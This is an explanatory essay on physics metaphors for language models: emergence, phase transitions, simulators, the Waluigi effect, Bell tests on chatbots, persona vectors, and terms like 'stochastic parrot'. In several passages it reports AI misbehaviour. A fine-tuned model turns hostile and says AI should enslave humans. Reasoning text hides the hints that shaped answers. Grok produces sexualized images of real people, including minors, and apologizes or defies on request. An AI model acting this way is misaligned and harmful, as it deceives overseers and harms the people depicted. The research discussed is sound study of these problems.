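Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued in 2023 that many of the jumps came from the way researchers scored the answers. They went through a list of claimed emergent abilities on BIG-bench and found that more than 92% appeared under just two of the benchmark's 39 preferred scoring rules. "Exact string match" gives a point only if the whole answer is right. "Multiple choice grade" gives a point only if the model assigns the right option the highest probability. (The 92% would mean more alongside the share of all BIG-bench results that use these two rules, since popular rules will account for many cases of anything.)

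Suppose an answer is ten tokens long, and the model has the same chance of getting each one right:

| Accuracy per token | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 0.001 |
| 0.80 | 2 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 1 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.60 |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 0.90 |

Accuracy per token rises by about a quarter between the second row and the last, while the exact-match score rises more than eightfold. The calculation assumes that errors are independent, though Schaeffer and colleagues accept that this isn't true of real models. Small tests exaggerate the effect. A model that gets half its tokens right has a 91% chance of scoring zero on a test of 100 questions, so it looks completely unable to do the task.

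Multiple-choice scoring creates a jump in another way. If a model raises the probability of the right answer to a yes-or-no question from 0.49 to 0.51, its accuracy on that question goes from 0 to 1. The Brier score, which for such questions is the squared gap between 1 and the probability of the right answer, changes only from 0.26 to 0.24.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the explanation on four GPT-3 models that multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit ones. Performance jumped sharply when they scored the answers by exact match. It improved smoothly when they scored the same answers by token edit distance, the number of tokens that must be added, deleted or replaced to correct an answer. With more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance on exact match. They also created "emergent abilities" in image networks, where nobody had reported any. In one case, a smooth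 curve turned into a jump when they gave a network credit only if it classified every handwritten digit in a set correctly.

Their mathematical model also shows why the jump isn't a phase transition. In it, the error per token (the negative logarithm of the right token's probability) falls as a power of the number of parameters. Suppose it falls tenfold whenever the model becomes 100 times larger. If a model with 1 billion parameters gives the right token a probability of 0.80, one with 100 billion gives it 0.98, and its chance of getting ten tokens right is again 0.80. The same holds at every size, so on the usual graph, where each step multiplies the number of parameters, the curve for ten-token answers is the one-token curve moved to the right. A longer answer delays the rise without making it steeper. If we treat the length of the answer as the size of the system, a phase transition would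 need the curve to steepen as answers get longer.

Wei and colleagues had seen part of this problem, warning that exact-match scoring could make gradual improvement look like emergence. On six BIG-bench tasks, they found that the models' error fell while their scores stayed near chance. But people who hear that an ability "emerged" will naturally look for a sudden change in the model, and are unlikely to ask how researchers scored it.

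### Jumps that smoother scores don't remove

Schaeffer and colleagues claimed only that some reported abilities appear to be mirages, and said that language models might still have emergent ones. Others went further. Stanford HAI's *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* suggested that people could perhaps put the concern "to bed". In December 2023 the leaders of the US House Science Committee sent the National Institute of Standards and Technology a letter about its AI safety research, with six signatories, three from each party (press release from the office of Rep. Valerie Foushee, *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research*, 2023). According to CSET, the committee wrote that "rigorous statistical analysis" had debunked Wei and colleagues' paper.

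Jason Wei, in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, replied that exact match is often what users want, since 37 is little help when the answer to 15 + 23 is 38. This justifies reporting exact match, but it doesn't show that the model changed suddenly. As evidence of sudden change, Wei pointed to a task involving the International Phonetic Alphabet, where even the smooth error measure had a large kink, and to some tasks where several partial-credit scores rose sharply at the same threshold. In Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?*, Alex Tamkin of Anthropic likewise says that some jumps remain with continuous scores or when the answer takes only one step.

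A smooth score can also mislead. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) objects that a score for multiple-choice questions should measure whether a model can tell right options from wrong ones, which the Brier score may not do. Suppose each question has four options, and the right one is equally often A, B, C or D. The Brier score adds up the squared errors in the probabilities the model gives all four options, so lower is better. A model that always puts all its probability on A averages 1.5, while one that always gives each option 0.25 scores 0.75, although neither knows anything about the questions. Smooth improvement in the Brier score may therefore come partly from models becoming less overconfident before they learn any answers.

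The same paper, as quoted in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), found that abilities on certain tasks appear once a model's pretraining error falls below a specific threshold, whether or not the score is continuous. If so, computation is the wrong quantity for the horizontal axis, because two models can reach the same error with different amounts of it.

### Sharp changes inside networks

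The term "phase transition" is more justified when researchers have watched a single network reorganize during training. One example is the formation of induction heads, which are attention heads that look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and raise the probability of the token that followed it. If a story mentions "Vernon Quill" and later says "Vernon", an induction head makes "Quill" more likely, even if the name never appeared in training. Researchers can test for such a head by giving the model a random sequence of tokens twice in a row and checking whether, during the repeat, the head attends to the token that followed the current one the first time. According to *The Geometry of Thought* (2026), Olsson and colleagues reported in 2022 that these heads appear during a phase transition in training, a distinct shift rather than gradual improvement.

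Another example is delayed generalization, or "grokking". Suppose a network learns addition on a 12-hour clock, where 9 + 5 = 2, and trains on 72 of the 144 possible sums. It soon memorizes those 72 but does little better than chance on the rest. If training continues long enough, its score on the unseen sums may climb quickly to nearly 100%, because it has found a method that works for all of them. *The Geometry of Thought* reports that researchers have treated this as a phase transition in how the network represents its inputs.

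In both cases the control parameter is the amount of training, and the network's design and data can stay the same. Researchers can also measure something inside the network, such as how strongly a head attends to the right earlier token, which is much more like an order parameter than a test score is. A graph of test scores alone would still be open to Schaeffer and colleagues' objection. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on networks' internal workings, points out that behavior and internal structure need not change at the same time or equally abruptly. It uses "phase transition" for any qualitative shift, sudden or not, although suddenness is what sets phase transitions apart in physics.

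*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) tries to rule out a scoring artifact by showing that several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary, jump together. This is better evidence than one all-or-nothing score, but the measures overlap, since a model that starts to produce new kinds of words will probably change both its vocabulary and its average word length. *The Geometry of Thought* reports that, for legal reasoning, a measure of the complexity of models' internal representations fell by 45% between 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, and compares this to broken symmetry. But a difference between two sizes doesn't show whether the change was sudden.

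Physicists define a phase transition in the limit of infinite system size. *Phase transition on a context-sensitive random language model with short range interactions* (2026) reports a transition in this sense, but its "language model" is a mathematical system that generates text from random grammars, not a trained network. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, asks anyone who claims emergence to name the sequence of models and the quantity they observed. Only then can others work out whether a sharp change is real, a product of the measurement, or present only in the limit.

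Krakauer and colleagues set a stricter standard. They call a language model's ability emergent only if the network has formed a simpler internal description that produces the ability, so that researchers can explain the behavior without following every weight. They note that a computer program may fail completely until someone adds the last line of code, and nobody would call its sudden success emergent. A better candidate is OthelloGPT, a small network trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello, which formed an internal representation of the board without any increase in scale. They are cautious even about this example, because another study found that the representation might be a large collection of separate rules of thumb.

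### Predicting abilities from smaller models

Wei conceded in 2023 that a smooth score would be very valuable if it could predict a larger model's exact-match score, but had seen no substantial evidence that it could. CSET adds that Schaeffer and colleagues chose their smooth scores after the jumps were known. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier finding that as few as 39% of tasks improve reliably with scale, and says that well-chosen scores reduce the irregularity but don't eliminate it. The paper's own experiments suggest that too little tuning can also hide a trend. The researchers found no usable trend in the error when they tried only 4 or 16 combinations of training settings for each small model, but found an accurate one when they tried 256.

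The newest method makes the test easier instead of changing the score. Van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, gave models part of a worked solution and still marked only the final answer. On GSM8K, a set of school-level math problems, a series of models called Delphi scored close to zero until training reached 10²² arithmetic operations. When the models could see half the words of each solution, even those with about a thousandth of that computation scored above 7%. The scores rose smoothly as the hints grew, roughly following

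score = σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃)

Here C is the logarithm of the computation, H is the size of the hint, and σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The full version adds a minimum and a maximum score. Researchers find the three β values from small models, then set H to zero to predict how a large model will score without a hint. If a hint of 0.5 raises the score as much as using ten times the computation, and a small model scores 30% with that hint, then a model trained with ten times the computation should score 30% without it.

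Van Adrichem and colleagues made their best forecast with a different kind of hint, in which a stronger model that had seen the solution influenced the choice of each token. Using only models trained with up to 10²⁰ operations, they predicted the score of a model trained with 10²³ operations to within 3 percentage points. The actual score was 25.9%, and an ordinary forecast from the same smaller models was 13 points too low. Across several model families and three tests, hints reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

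This is strong evidence that a flat line of near-zero scores can hide a predictable trend, but the large models already existed, so these weren't forecasts of unknown results. The method also needs a correct worked solution to every problem. Only one of the five model families was a purpose-built series trained on a single recipe. When van Adrichem and colleagues used one training run for each amount of computation instead of averaging several, the mean error for the Delphi models rose from 3.3 to 10.2 points. They have not yet tried hints on safety tests or on agents that carry out long tasks.

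The choice of score affects even simple comparisons. Van Adrichem and colleagues ranked seven weak models on Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test, first by average score and then by how often at least one of 50 attempts succeeded. The two rankings agreed barely more than would be expected by chance.

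## Simulators, superposition and attractors: physics words for a chatbot's character

People now use physics terms to describe language models' personalities as well as their abilities. Since 2022, contributors to AI forums have described the characters a model can play as a "superposition" that "collapses", and have called some of those characters "attractors". At first nobody could measure any of this, but researchers can now measure some character traits inside a network, so they can check a few of the early claims.

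### One network, many characters

In September 2022, shortly before the release of ChatGPT, the pseudonymous writer janus published the essay "Simulators". Scott Alexander's *Janus Simulators* brought it to a wider audience. Alexander explains that earlier writers had sorted imagined AI systems into types such as genies, which carry out orders, and oracles, which answer questions. janus argued that models like GPT-3 fit none of these types. In janus's account, such a model is a simulator, a rule for continuing text, and the characters in the text are its "simulacra". One network can write the lines of both a burglar and a police officer, just as the laws of physics govern both without favoring either. A foolish answer from one character therefore doesn't show the limits of the network.

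The word "simulator" can mean two things. In the weak sense, sampling text is a simulation because the software applies the same rule to the text repeatedly. This is true of every language model by construction, so no observation could contradict it. In the strong sense, the network represents a situation, such as who is in a room, and uses that representation to predict what happens next. This could be false, and researchers can look for such a representation, as they did for the board in OthelloGPT.

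Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds developed the idea in *Role play with large language models*, published in Nature in 2023, using the game of twenty questions. A human player picks an object at the start, but a chatbot that says it has picked one may not have written anything down. If the user regenerates its final answer, it may name a different object that fits all its earlier replies. Shanahan and colleagues describe the chatbot as maintaining a superposition of characters, each with a different object in mind. Put more plainly, several objects still have some probability, and the software draws one of them. A reasoning model that writes the object in its hidden notes can stick to it.

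### Superposition as a weighted average

Cleo Nardo's *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)*, published on LessWrong in 2023, gives each character in the superposition an "amplitude". In quantum physics, an amplitude is a number, possibly negative or complex, whose squared size gives a probability. Nardo's amplitudes are ordinary weights that change with the prompt, roughly according to Bayes' rule.

Suppose a helpful character has a weight of 0.9 and a rude one a weight of 0.1. The helpful character would produce a certain token with probability 0.2, and the rude one with probability 0.9. The model then produces the token with probability 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.27. If the token appears, the rude character's weight rises to 0.09 ÷ 0.27, or one third. Nardo would call a complete shift of this kind a collapse, but the calculation is the same one a doctor uses to update the probability of a disease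 after a test result.

Quantum amplitudes can also cancel. If light can reach a point by two routes with amplitudes of 0.5 and −0.5, either route alone gives a probability of 0.25, but the two together give zero. The two characters in the example can't cancel this way, because the token's probability stays between 0.2 and 0.9 however we weight them.

Nardo raises a deeper problem in replies to readers. There is more than one way to divide a model into characters. Suppose a chatbot answers two yes-or-no questions, and all four combinations of answers are equally likely. We could describe it as one character who answers at random, or as a mixture of four characters, each with a fixed pair of answers. Both descriptions fit every possible observation. Nardo writes that this leaves the theory "either ill-defined, arbitrary, or trivial" unless someone finds a reason to prefer one division, and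 compares the problem to a similar one in quantum mechanics.

Researchers who study the internals of neural networks use "superposition" for something unrelated. A layer whose vectors have 1,000 entries has room for only 1,000 directions at right angles, but it can represent many more features if their directions overlap slightly. In two dimensions, for example, three features can point 120 degrees apart. The overlap causes some interference between features, and researchers can calculate the amount from the vectors.

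### Bell tests on chatbots

Some researchers mean the comparison with quantum physics more literally, and it is older than chatbots. *Towards a quantum evolutionary scheme* noted that early language software and quantum mechanics both use vector spaces. In *A quantum semantic framework for natural language processing* (2025), Agostino, Le Thien and colleagues argue that a sentence has no definite meaning until someone interprets it, much as a particle may lack a definite property until someone measures it. They write a "semantic Schrödinger equation" with its own version of Planck's constant, but give that constant no value. They then run a version of a Bell test without using the equation.

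Physicists use Bell tests to find out whether pairs of particles carry fixed answers to every measurement. In Agostino and colleagues' version, chatbots interpret a sentence containing two ambiguous words, such as "trunk" and "bow". Four personas, A, A′, B and B′, might include a surgeon and a bus driver. Each persona's choice of meaning for a word counts as +1 or −1. E(A,B) is the average agreement between A and B, which is 1 if they always agree and −1 if they never do. The test combines four such averages:

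S = E(A,B) − E(A,B′) + E(A′,B) + E(A′,B′)

If all four personas have definite answers, S can't exceed 2. For one word, the sum equals A × (B − B′) + A′ × (B + B′). B and B′ are either equal or opposite, so one bracket is zero and the other is 2 or −2. Quantum particles can reach 2√2, or about 2.83, and the highest value arithmetic allows is 4.

Agostino and colleagues ran the test eight times. The highest value, 2.8, came from only five trials, and another run of five gave 1.2. The largest run, with 200 trials, gave 1.83, which is below the limit.

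The values above 2 also have a problem. As Agostino and colleagues describe the method, every trial records an answer from all four personas. The argument about the brackets then applies to each trial separately, so the average can't exceed 2 whatever the chatbots reply. The higher values must come from some other step, such as averaging the four terms over different trials. In that case, chance alone could push the result above 2. Suppose A picks meanings at random and the other three personas always pick the first one. The true value of S is 2, but if each term comes from its own ten trials, the measured value will exceed 2 about 41% of the time.

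In a much larger follow-up, *The production of meaning in the processing of natural language*, Agostino, Le Thien and colleagues (2026) collected about 32,700 trials from 32 models, with ten trials for each combination of settings. S exceeded 2 in 35.6% of the combinations and reached a maximum of 4.0. They conclude that no fixed meanings assigned to a network's internal states can fully explain how it interprets text. But they ran the four personas as separate copies of a model with no shared information, and S can't exceed 2 in the long run for such copies either. The spread of S was almost unrelated to the models' scores on other tests. They take this as a sign that the spread measures something new, though random noise would also be unrelated to those scores.

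They claim only that quantum mathematics describes chatbots' behavior better, not that chatbots contain quantum processes. In the 2025 paper, Agostino and colleagues also warn that a high value could arise if one persona's setting directly affects another's answer. This is easy to arrange when one prompt contains both settings. A program could toss a coin for its first answer and repeat that answer as its second, unless the prompt contains A and B′, in which case it gives the opposite. The four averages are then 1, −1, 1 and 1, and S is 4. *On the applicability of Kolmogorov's theory of probability* (2026) makes the general point with a mathematical example that reaches the maximum value using ordinary probability. In this example, the detectors' random behavior depends on their settings.

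In *Identifying Quantum Structure in AI Language* (2025), Diederik Aerts and colleagues put both settings of a Bell test in one prompt. They asked models to choose combinations of an animal and a sound, such as "cat growls", and obtained a value of 4. They described this result as much stronger entanglement. Sienicki (2026) objects that a model's internal state depends on the whole prompt, so the conditions of a real Bell test don't hold, and points out that 4 is more than quantum physics allows.

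Psychologists have had the same difficulty in studying people. In *Is there contextuality in behavioral and social systems?* (2015), Dzhafarov, Zhang and Kujala corrected for direct influence by subtracting how much each answer's average shifts with the question asked alongside it. If S is 2.5 but these shifts total 0.6, direct influence can explain the excess of 0.5 over 2. The three researchers found no remaining excess in data from opinion polls, visual illusions and word combinations. *On Contextuality in Behavioral Data* (2015) adds that one may still turn up, and *Contents, Contexts, and Basics of Contextuality* (2021) cites a later paper that reports one in human decisions. But the correction can't detect every direct influence. In the coin-toss program, each answer is +1 half the time whatever the settings, so there is no shift to subtract.

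Aerts and colleagues also fitted word frequencies to the Bose–Einstein formula, which physicists use for particles such as photons. They treated a word's rank as its energy, so the most common word has the lowest energy. A simple version of the formula gives the word at rank i a frequency of 1 ÷ (e^(i/B) − 1), where B is a constant. When i is much smaller than B, this is nearly B ÷ i. If B is 10,000, the most common word appears about 10,000 times, the second about 5,000 and the tenth about 1,000. Linguists have known this pattern as Zipf's law since the first half of the 20th century. Sienicki says the formula should be compared with standard descriptions of word frequency, not just the weak alternative that Aerts and colleagues chose.

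Two of Aerts's co-authors, Sassoli de Bianchi and Leporini (2026), replied to the criticism. They accept that the experiment was exploratory and needs stricter controls, that using vectors doesn't make a system quantum, and that shuffling all the words in a text leaves the Bose–Einstein fit unchanged. They defend a broader definition of entanglement as a connection of meaning between concepts. That definition is legitimate, but under it a high value of S is no longer evidence of what physicists call entanglement.

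### What an attractor would have to do

Showing that a system has an attractor requires defining its possible states, then showing that it reaches the same one from a range of starting points and returns there after a disturbance. A pendulum with friction meets these requirements. Its state is its angle and speed, it ends up hanging still, and it does so again after a push.

*Simulators seminar sequence 2 semiotic physics*, a post from January 2023, tried to define physics terms for language models. It treats each token as a state, a sequence of tokens as a trajectory, and the network as the law of motion. Readers objected to the first definition because the next token depends on more than the latest one. In 3.14159, the first 1 is followed by a 4 and the second by a 5. If we use the whole text as the state instead, the system can never return to an earlier state, because the text keeps getting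 longer. We then need a way to decide when two texts are similar. The post suggests using software that turns sentences into vectors, but doesn't use it to identify any attractors.

According to the post's first theorem, the probability of any particular sequence shrinks toward zero as the sequence grows, which is wrong as stated. Suppose that after n zeros in a row, a model's chance of writing another is 1 − 1/(n + 1)². After the first zero, the chance that it writes zeros forever is ¾ × 8/9 × 15/16 and so on, which equals one half. The seminar's organizers corrected the theorem by assuming that no token's probability gets arbitrarily close to 1. They also acknowledged that the theory couldn't yet answer in detail the questions they had started with. Their most useful observation was that an older OpenAI model, when generating coin flips, tended to continue the pattern after four or five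 identical results in a row. A follow-up, *A note on semiotic physics*, calls simulators "multiverse generators", which means that the same prompt can have different continuations, depending on the random draws.

### The Waluigi effect

Nardo's "Waluigi effect" is the claim that training a model to have a good trait makes it easier to bring out the opposite trait. The name comes from Waluigi, the villainous counterpart of Luigi in Nintendo's video games. Nardo argues that most of the effort in describing a character goes into specifying its traits, and that reversing them takes very little extra effort. Stories also often pair a hero with an opposite, and a rule against something suggests that someone has been doing it.

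*Thoughts on the Waluigi Effect* separates this from Nardo's second claim, which it calls the "Waluigi Collapse Conjecture". Nardo reasoned that a villain can pretend to be good, while a truly good character never behaves badly. One bad reply would therefore permanently eliminate the good character, but no good reply could eliminate the villain. Collapse into the villain would become more certain as the conversation went on.

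Readers found the mistake. Suppose the good character always gives good replies, the villain gives good and bad ones equally often, and both start with a weight of one half. Every good reply then counts as evidence against the villain:

| Good replies so far | Villain's weight | Chance that the next reply is bad |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 25% |
| 1 | 1/3 | 17% |
| 3 | 1/9 | 6% |
| 10 | 1/1,025 | 0.05% |

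The chance of ever seeing a bad reply is only 50%, even in an endless conversation. Nardo accepted that the original mathematics was probably wrong. Another reader then pointed out that part of the claim could still hold, because a model can read only a limited amount of text. If it can read only the last ten replies, the villain's weight never falls below 1/1,025, and a bad reply becomes over 99% likely within 10,000 replies. But if it can read the last 1,000, the minimum weight is about 10⁻³⁰¹, so a collapse of this kind would effectively never happen.

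In the discussion, Nardo wrote that "attractor" might be the wrong word and that the change is not inevitable. The claim was about an absorbing state, which a system can enter but not leave. Nardo's evidence was a set of conversations in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot, Sydney, became rude and never turned polite again. People tend to share the most dramatic conversations, so these examples can't show how often a chatbot recovers. A fair test would be to continue many conversations with neutral messages right after the first rude reply and count how many become polite again.

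### The "spiritual bliss attractor"

In May 2025 Anthropic published a system card, a report on a model's testing, for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. One section describes conversations between two copies of Claude that had no task. In 200 such conversations between copies of Opus 4, each 30 turns long, the word "consciousness" appeared in every transcript, about 96 times on average. According to a passage quoted in IFLScience's *The Spiritual Bliss Attractor*, most conversations had turned to cosmic unity or collective consciousness by turn 30, often with Sanskrit, emoji or blank space. Anthropic named this the "spiritual bliss" attractor state. Stuff's *AI models might be drawn to spiritual bliss* (2025) describes the phrase as awkward and reports at least 15 uses of "spiritual" in the system card.

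These are much better data than a handful of shared chats, and the conversations did converge, but the state is loosely defined. The IFLScience passage says "most" conversations reached these themes, while Nardo's later post *‘Spiritual bliss’ attractor state* puts the figure at about 100%. The range of starting points also matters. When Anthropic gave models specific tasks or roles, including harmful ones, the models reached the state within 50 turns in only about 13% of interactions.

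In *The Claude Bliss Attractor*, Alexander explains in plain terms that Anthropic trained Claude to be compassionate, open-minded and curious, which made its character "kind of a hippie". When two copies talk, each responds to the other's slight leaning that way and adds its own. Jake Eaton, interviewing the Anthropic researchers Bowman and Fish in *Claude Finds God*, likewise called the process a sort of feedback loop.

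A feedback loop can produce a true attractor. Suppose we score each message for mysticism, and each reply's score is 0.9 times the previous message's score, plus 1. A conversation that starts at 0 reaches 9.6 after 30 turns and levels off at 10. If an interruption then lowers the score by 5, ten turns later the conversation is only 1.7 points behind an undisturbed one. But suppose each reply instead scores 0.32 more than the last. This conversation also reaches 9.6 after 30 turns, but it has no level to return to, and after the same interruption it stays 5 points behind. Anthropic's word counts fit both accounts. To tell them apart, researchers could insert a message about tax law and track the scores that follow. The first account would also explain why ordinary users rarely see the effect, because a person who keeps sending messages that score 0 would get replies that score only 1.

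### Measuring a character inside the network

The strongest evidence that models learn whole characters came from an experiment on computer code. In February 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't tell the user. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to questions unrelated to code about 20% of the time, sometimes saying that AI should enslave humans. Betley and colleagues had selected the questions, so 20% isn't a general rate. They called the effect emergent misalignment. In a control experiment, the user asked for the same flawed code for a security class, and the model trained on those examples didn't become hostile. The flawed code alone therefore can't explain the result, and it seems to matter what kind of assistant would write it for an unsuspecting user.

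Later that year, OpenAI researchers looked inside such models and found a direction in the network's vectors that was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Pushing the vectors in this direction made a normal model misaligned, and pushing them the other way made a misaligned one behave better. Further training on a few hundred harmless examples also restored good behavior.

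*Persona Vectors* (2025), by Runjin Chen and colleagues working with Anthropic, gives a general procedure for finding such directions. The researchers prompt a model to show a trait, such as sycophancy, and then its opposite. They average the network's internal vectors over each set of answers and subtract the second average from the first. If the averages were (3, 1) and (1, 1), the persona vector would be (2, 0). Researchers can then measure how far a new answer lies in that direction, or add the vector to the network's internal vectors to strengthen the trait. They tested vectors for evil, sycophancy and hallucination in two open models. Training that moved a model along one of these vectors tended to increase the trait in its answers, with correlations between 0.76 and 0.97. A language model scored the traits, so the results depend partly on its judgment.

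This gives a "character" an operational definition, which Nardo's amplitudes lacked. It also reduces the problem of dividing a model into characters, because the researchers state which two sets of answers they are comparing. But a different comparison would give a different vector, so the method doesn't reveal a single correct list of the characters in a model.

In January 2026 Christina Lu and colleagues, also working with Anthropic, applied a similar method to the assistant itself. For *The Assistant Axis*, they had three open models play 275 roles and recorded the internal vectors for each. The roles differed mainly in how closely they resembled the ordinary assistant, with consultants and reviewers near the assistant end of this axis and ghosts and hermits near the other. A similar axis already existed in models that hadn't yet been trained as assistants. This supports janus's claim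 that the assistant is one of many characters a network can produce, though it doesn't show that the network simulates a world around those characters.

Lu and colleagues also tracked the models through long conversations. The models stayed close to the assistant during coding and writing tasks, but drifted away when users discussed their emotional troubles or pressed the model about its own nature. To limit the drift, the researchers reset any vector that moved too far from the assistant's normal range. This roughly halved harmful responses to prompts designed to draw the model into a harmful role, without lowering scores on tests of ability.

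This drift resembles what Nardo and others had noticed in Bing, but it didn't behave like a permanent collapse. The model's position after each reply depended mostly on the user's latest message, not on its previous position. A character could therefore recover when the subject changes, but two copies of a model talking to each other could also move each other steadily further from where they started.

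Emergent misalignment doesn't establish the Waluigi effect. Both suggest one change can reverse many traits together, but Betley and colleagues trained their model on bad behavior, whereas Nardo predicted that training on good behavior would make bad behavior easier to elicit. A direct test would train several copies of one model toward kindness by different amounts, then measure how strong a push along a cruelty vector each copy needs before it becomes cruel. If Nardo is right, the copies trained most toward kindness should need the smallest push.

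## Parrots, blurry pictures and minds: everyday metaphors and their effect on readers

Far more people read that a chatbot is a parrot, or that it hallucinates or thinks, than read about Bell tests on chatbots. In "The metaphors of artificial intelligence", a 2024 essay in the journal Science, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued that people who regard a language model as an individual mind tend to trust it, test it and apply the law to it differently from people who regard it as something like a library. Researchers can check how well each comparison fits the models. They can also check whether the wording changes what readers believe, but few have.

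### Parrots and blurry pictures

Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues introduced the term "stochastic parrot" in 2021 ("stochastic" means involving chance). They described a language model as a system that stitches together pieces of language from its training data according to how likely they are to go together, without reference to meaning. They were right that software can produce a fluent sentence by sampling from probabilities, so fluency alone is poor evidence of understanding.

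But many people take the phrase to mean that a model only repeats what it was fed, or looks no further ahead than the next word. In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied how a Claude model completes a rhyme. After a line ending in "grab it", the model's internal vectors represented "rabbit" before it produced the first word of the next line, which ended in "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed this representation, the line ended in "habit" instead. A defender of the parrot metaphor can reply that none of this involves meaning. The defender then needs an operational definition of meaning, because without one no achievement could count against the claim, not even the disproof of a conjecture that had stood since 1946.

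The writer Ted Chiang called ChatGPT "a blurry JPEG of the web" in the New Yorker in 2023. A JPEG saves space by discarding some of a picture's detail. Chiang gave the example of a photocopier that saved space by storing similar-looking patches only once. It copied a floor plan with rooms of 14.13, 21.11 and 17.42 square meters and labeled all three 14.13. The copy looked sharp, so the mistake was hard to spot without the original.

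The arithmetic supports Chiang. Morris and colleagues estimated in 2025 that GPT-style models can memorize about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, a model with 8 billion parameters could hold about 3.6 gigabytes. Meta trained a model of that size on 15 trillion tokens, which take up roughly 60,000 gigabytes.

But the loss of detail is very uneven. Cooper and colleagues found in 2025 that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorized 42% of the first Harry Potter book well enough to reproduce the next 50 tokens exactly at least half the time when given the preceding text. That takes a typical probability of about 98.6% per token, since 0.986⁵⁰ is about one half. Many other books left only faint traces. Most people don't imagine such uneven loss when they hear "blurry", and the difference matters to an author whose work the model has memorized.

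### Hallucination, thinking and aliens

"Hallucination" rightly suggests that a false answer can look just like a true one. It also suggests perception, as Bender has objected, and a model that invents a reference hasn't misperceived anything. "Bluffing" better fits a mechanism that Lindsey and colleagues found in the Claude model they studied. A signal for declining to answer was on by default, and a familiar name turned it off. When they turned it off artificially for an invented person, Michael Batkin, the model answered that Batkin played chess. This resembles someone who mistakes a stranger's name for a familiar one and then bluffs. "Bluffing" is also a better fit for Kalai and colleagues' explanation, that developers' tests reward guessing.

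"Thinking" has become a product feature of reasoning models. The word is partly apt, because writing out steps helps a model solve harder problems, but it also encourages people to read those steps as a record of how the model reached its answer. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in 2025 by adding hints to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1's 39%. This shows that the text is an unreliable account of the models' thinking, but not that they weren't thinking, since people also misreport their reasons.

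Other writers call AI an "alien" intelligence. The metaphor is useful because it discourages readers from assuming that a model works the way a person with the same test score would. Lindsey and colleagues found that their model adds 36 and 59 along two paths at once, one that estimates the sum and one that works out that it ends in 5. When asked how it got 95, the model described carrying the one, the method taught in school.

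Yet the AI systems described as alien learned nearly everything from human writing. Marcel Binz and colleagues (2025) further trained a Llama model on more than 10 million choices that about 60,000 people had made in psychology experiments. The resulting model, Centaur, generally predicted the choices of new participants better than psychologists' own models did. This doesn't settle how human-like Centaur's underlying process is, because an alien that studied people for long enough might predict their choices equally well. But the result makes it harder to maintain that human behavior is foreign to these systems.

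### Plainer words, and a defense of mental ones

Bender and Inie want writers to avoid words for thought and conversation when describing AI. They also object to sentences that make the software the actor, such as "ChatGPT helps the students", because these leave out the people who build and use it. They object to "co-write" because it presents a tool as a colleague. They prefer to say that a model is "good for" summarizing rather than "good at" it.

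They give two kinds of reason. The first is that a sentence about what "the AI" decided may be inaccurate, or may hide a company's decision, however readers interpret it. The second is that human-like language leads to misplaced trust and over-reliance, which is a prediction about readers and so depends on evidence of how they respond. Following the advice also takes effort. Joanna Bryson, a professor of ethics and technology, told the journalist James Ball that she searches her own drafts for every "AI" to make sure she hasn't used it as a noun (*Anthropomorphism Is Breaking Our Ability to Judge AI*, 2026).

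The best-known defense of mental words comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026), a review of the subject, describes his "intentional stance" as a strategy of treating a system as if it had beliefs, desires and goals, because this predicts its behavior most effectively. The usual example is a chess program. Someone who supposes that the program "wants" to win and "knows" the rules will correctly expect it to capture an undefended queen. Nobody can predict its next move by following the electrons, and few people could do it by reading the code.

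On this view, we should use a mental word only if it helps us predict something, so we can test each word separately. "The chatbot wants to please me" predicts that it will tend to agree with a leading question, and it usually does. That doesn't show whether the chatbot feels anything. Other mental words suggest predictions that fail, and early in 2026 several newsrooms relied on one of them.

### Grok's "apology"

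In late December 2025, users of X were getting Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to produce sexualized images of real people, including children. On January 2, Reuters' *Grok says safeguard lapses led to images of ‘minors in minimal clothing’* (2026) reported that Grok had "said" there were lapses in its safeguards and that improvements were under way. *Grok Can't Apologize. Grok Isn't Sentient* (Molloy, 2026) collected headlines in which CNBC reported that Grok was "urgently fixing" the problem and Newsweek reported that it had apologized. A subheading in the Guardian attributed the promise of a fix to xAI itself.

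xAI had promised nothing. Its press office had answered Reuters with a stock reply, "legacy media lies". The apology existed because a user had asked Grok to write a "heartfelt" one. As Techdirt's *Journalistic Malpractice* (2026) recounts, another user then asked for "a defiant non-apology", and Grok produced a note telling critics to log off. Others got the apology in the style of Jar Jar Binks, a character from Star Wars.

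The intentional stance shows what went wrong here. If Grok regretted the images, we would expect it to still regret them when the next person asked, and to stop making more. It did neither. After the apology, Grok produced at least 90 images of women in swimsuits or various states of undress in under five minutes, according to a Wired count cited by Techdirt. A reporter could have discovered the problem in a minute by asking Grok for the opposite statement. X did post a real statement in mid-January. According to an Associated Press report carried by PBS, it said Grok would no longer edit photos to show real people in revealing clothing where that is illegal.

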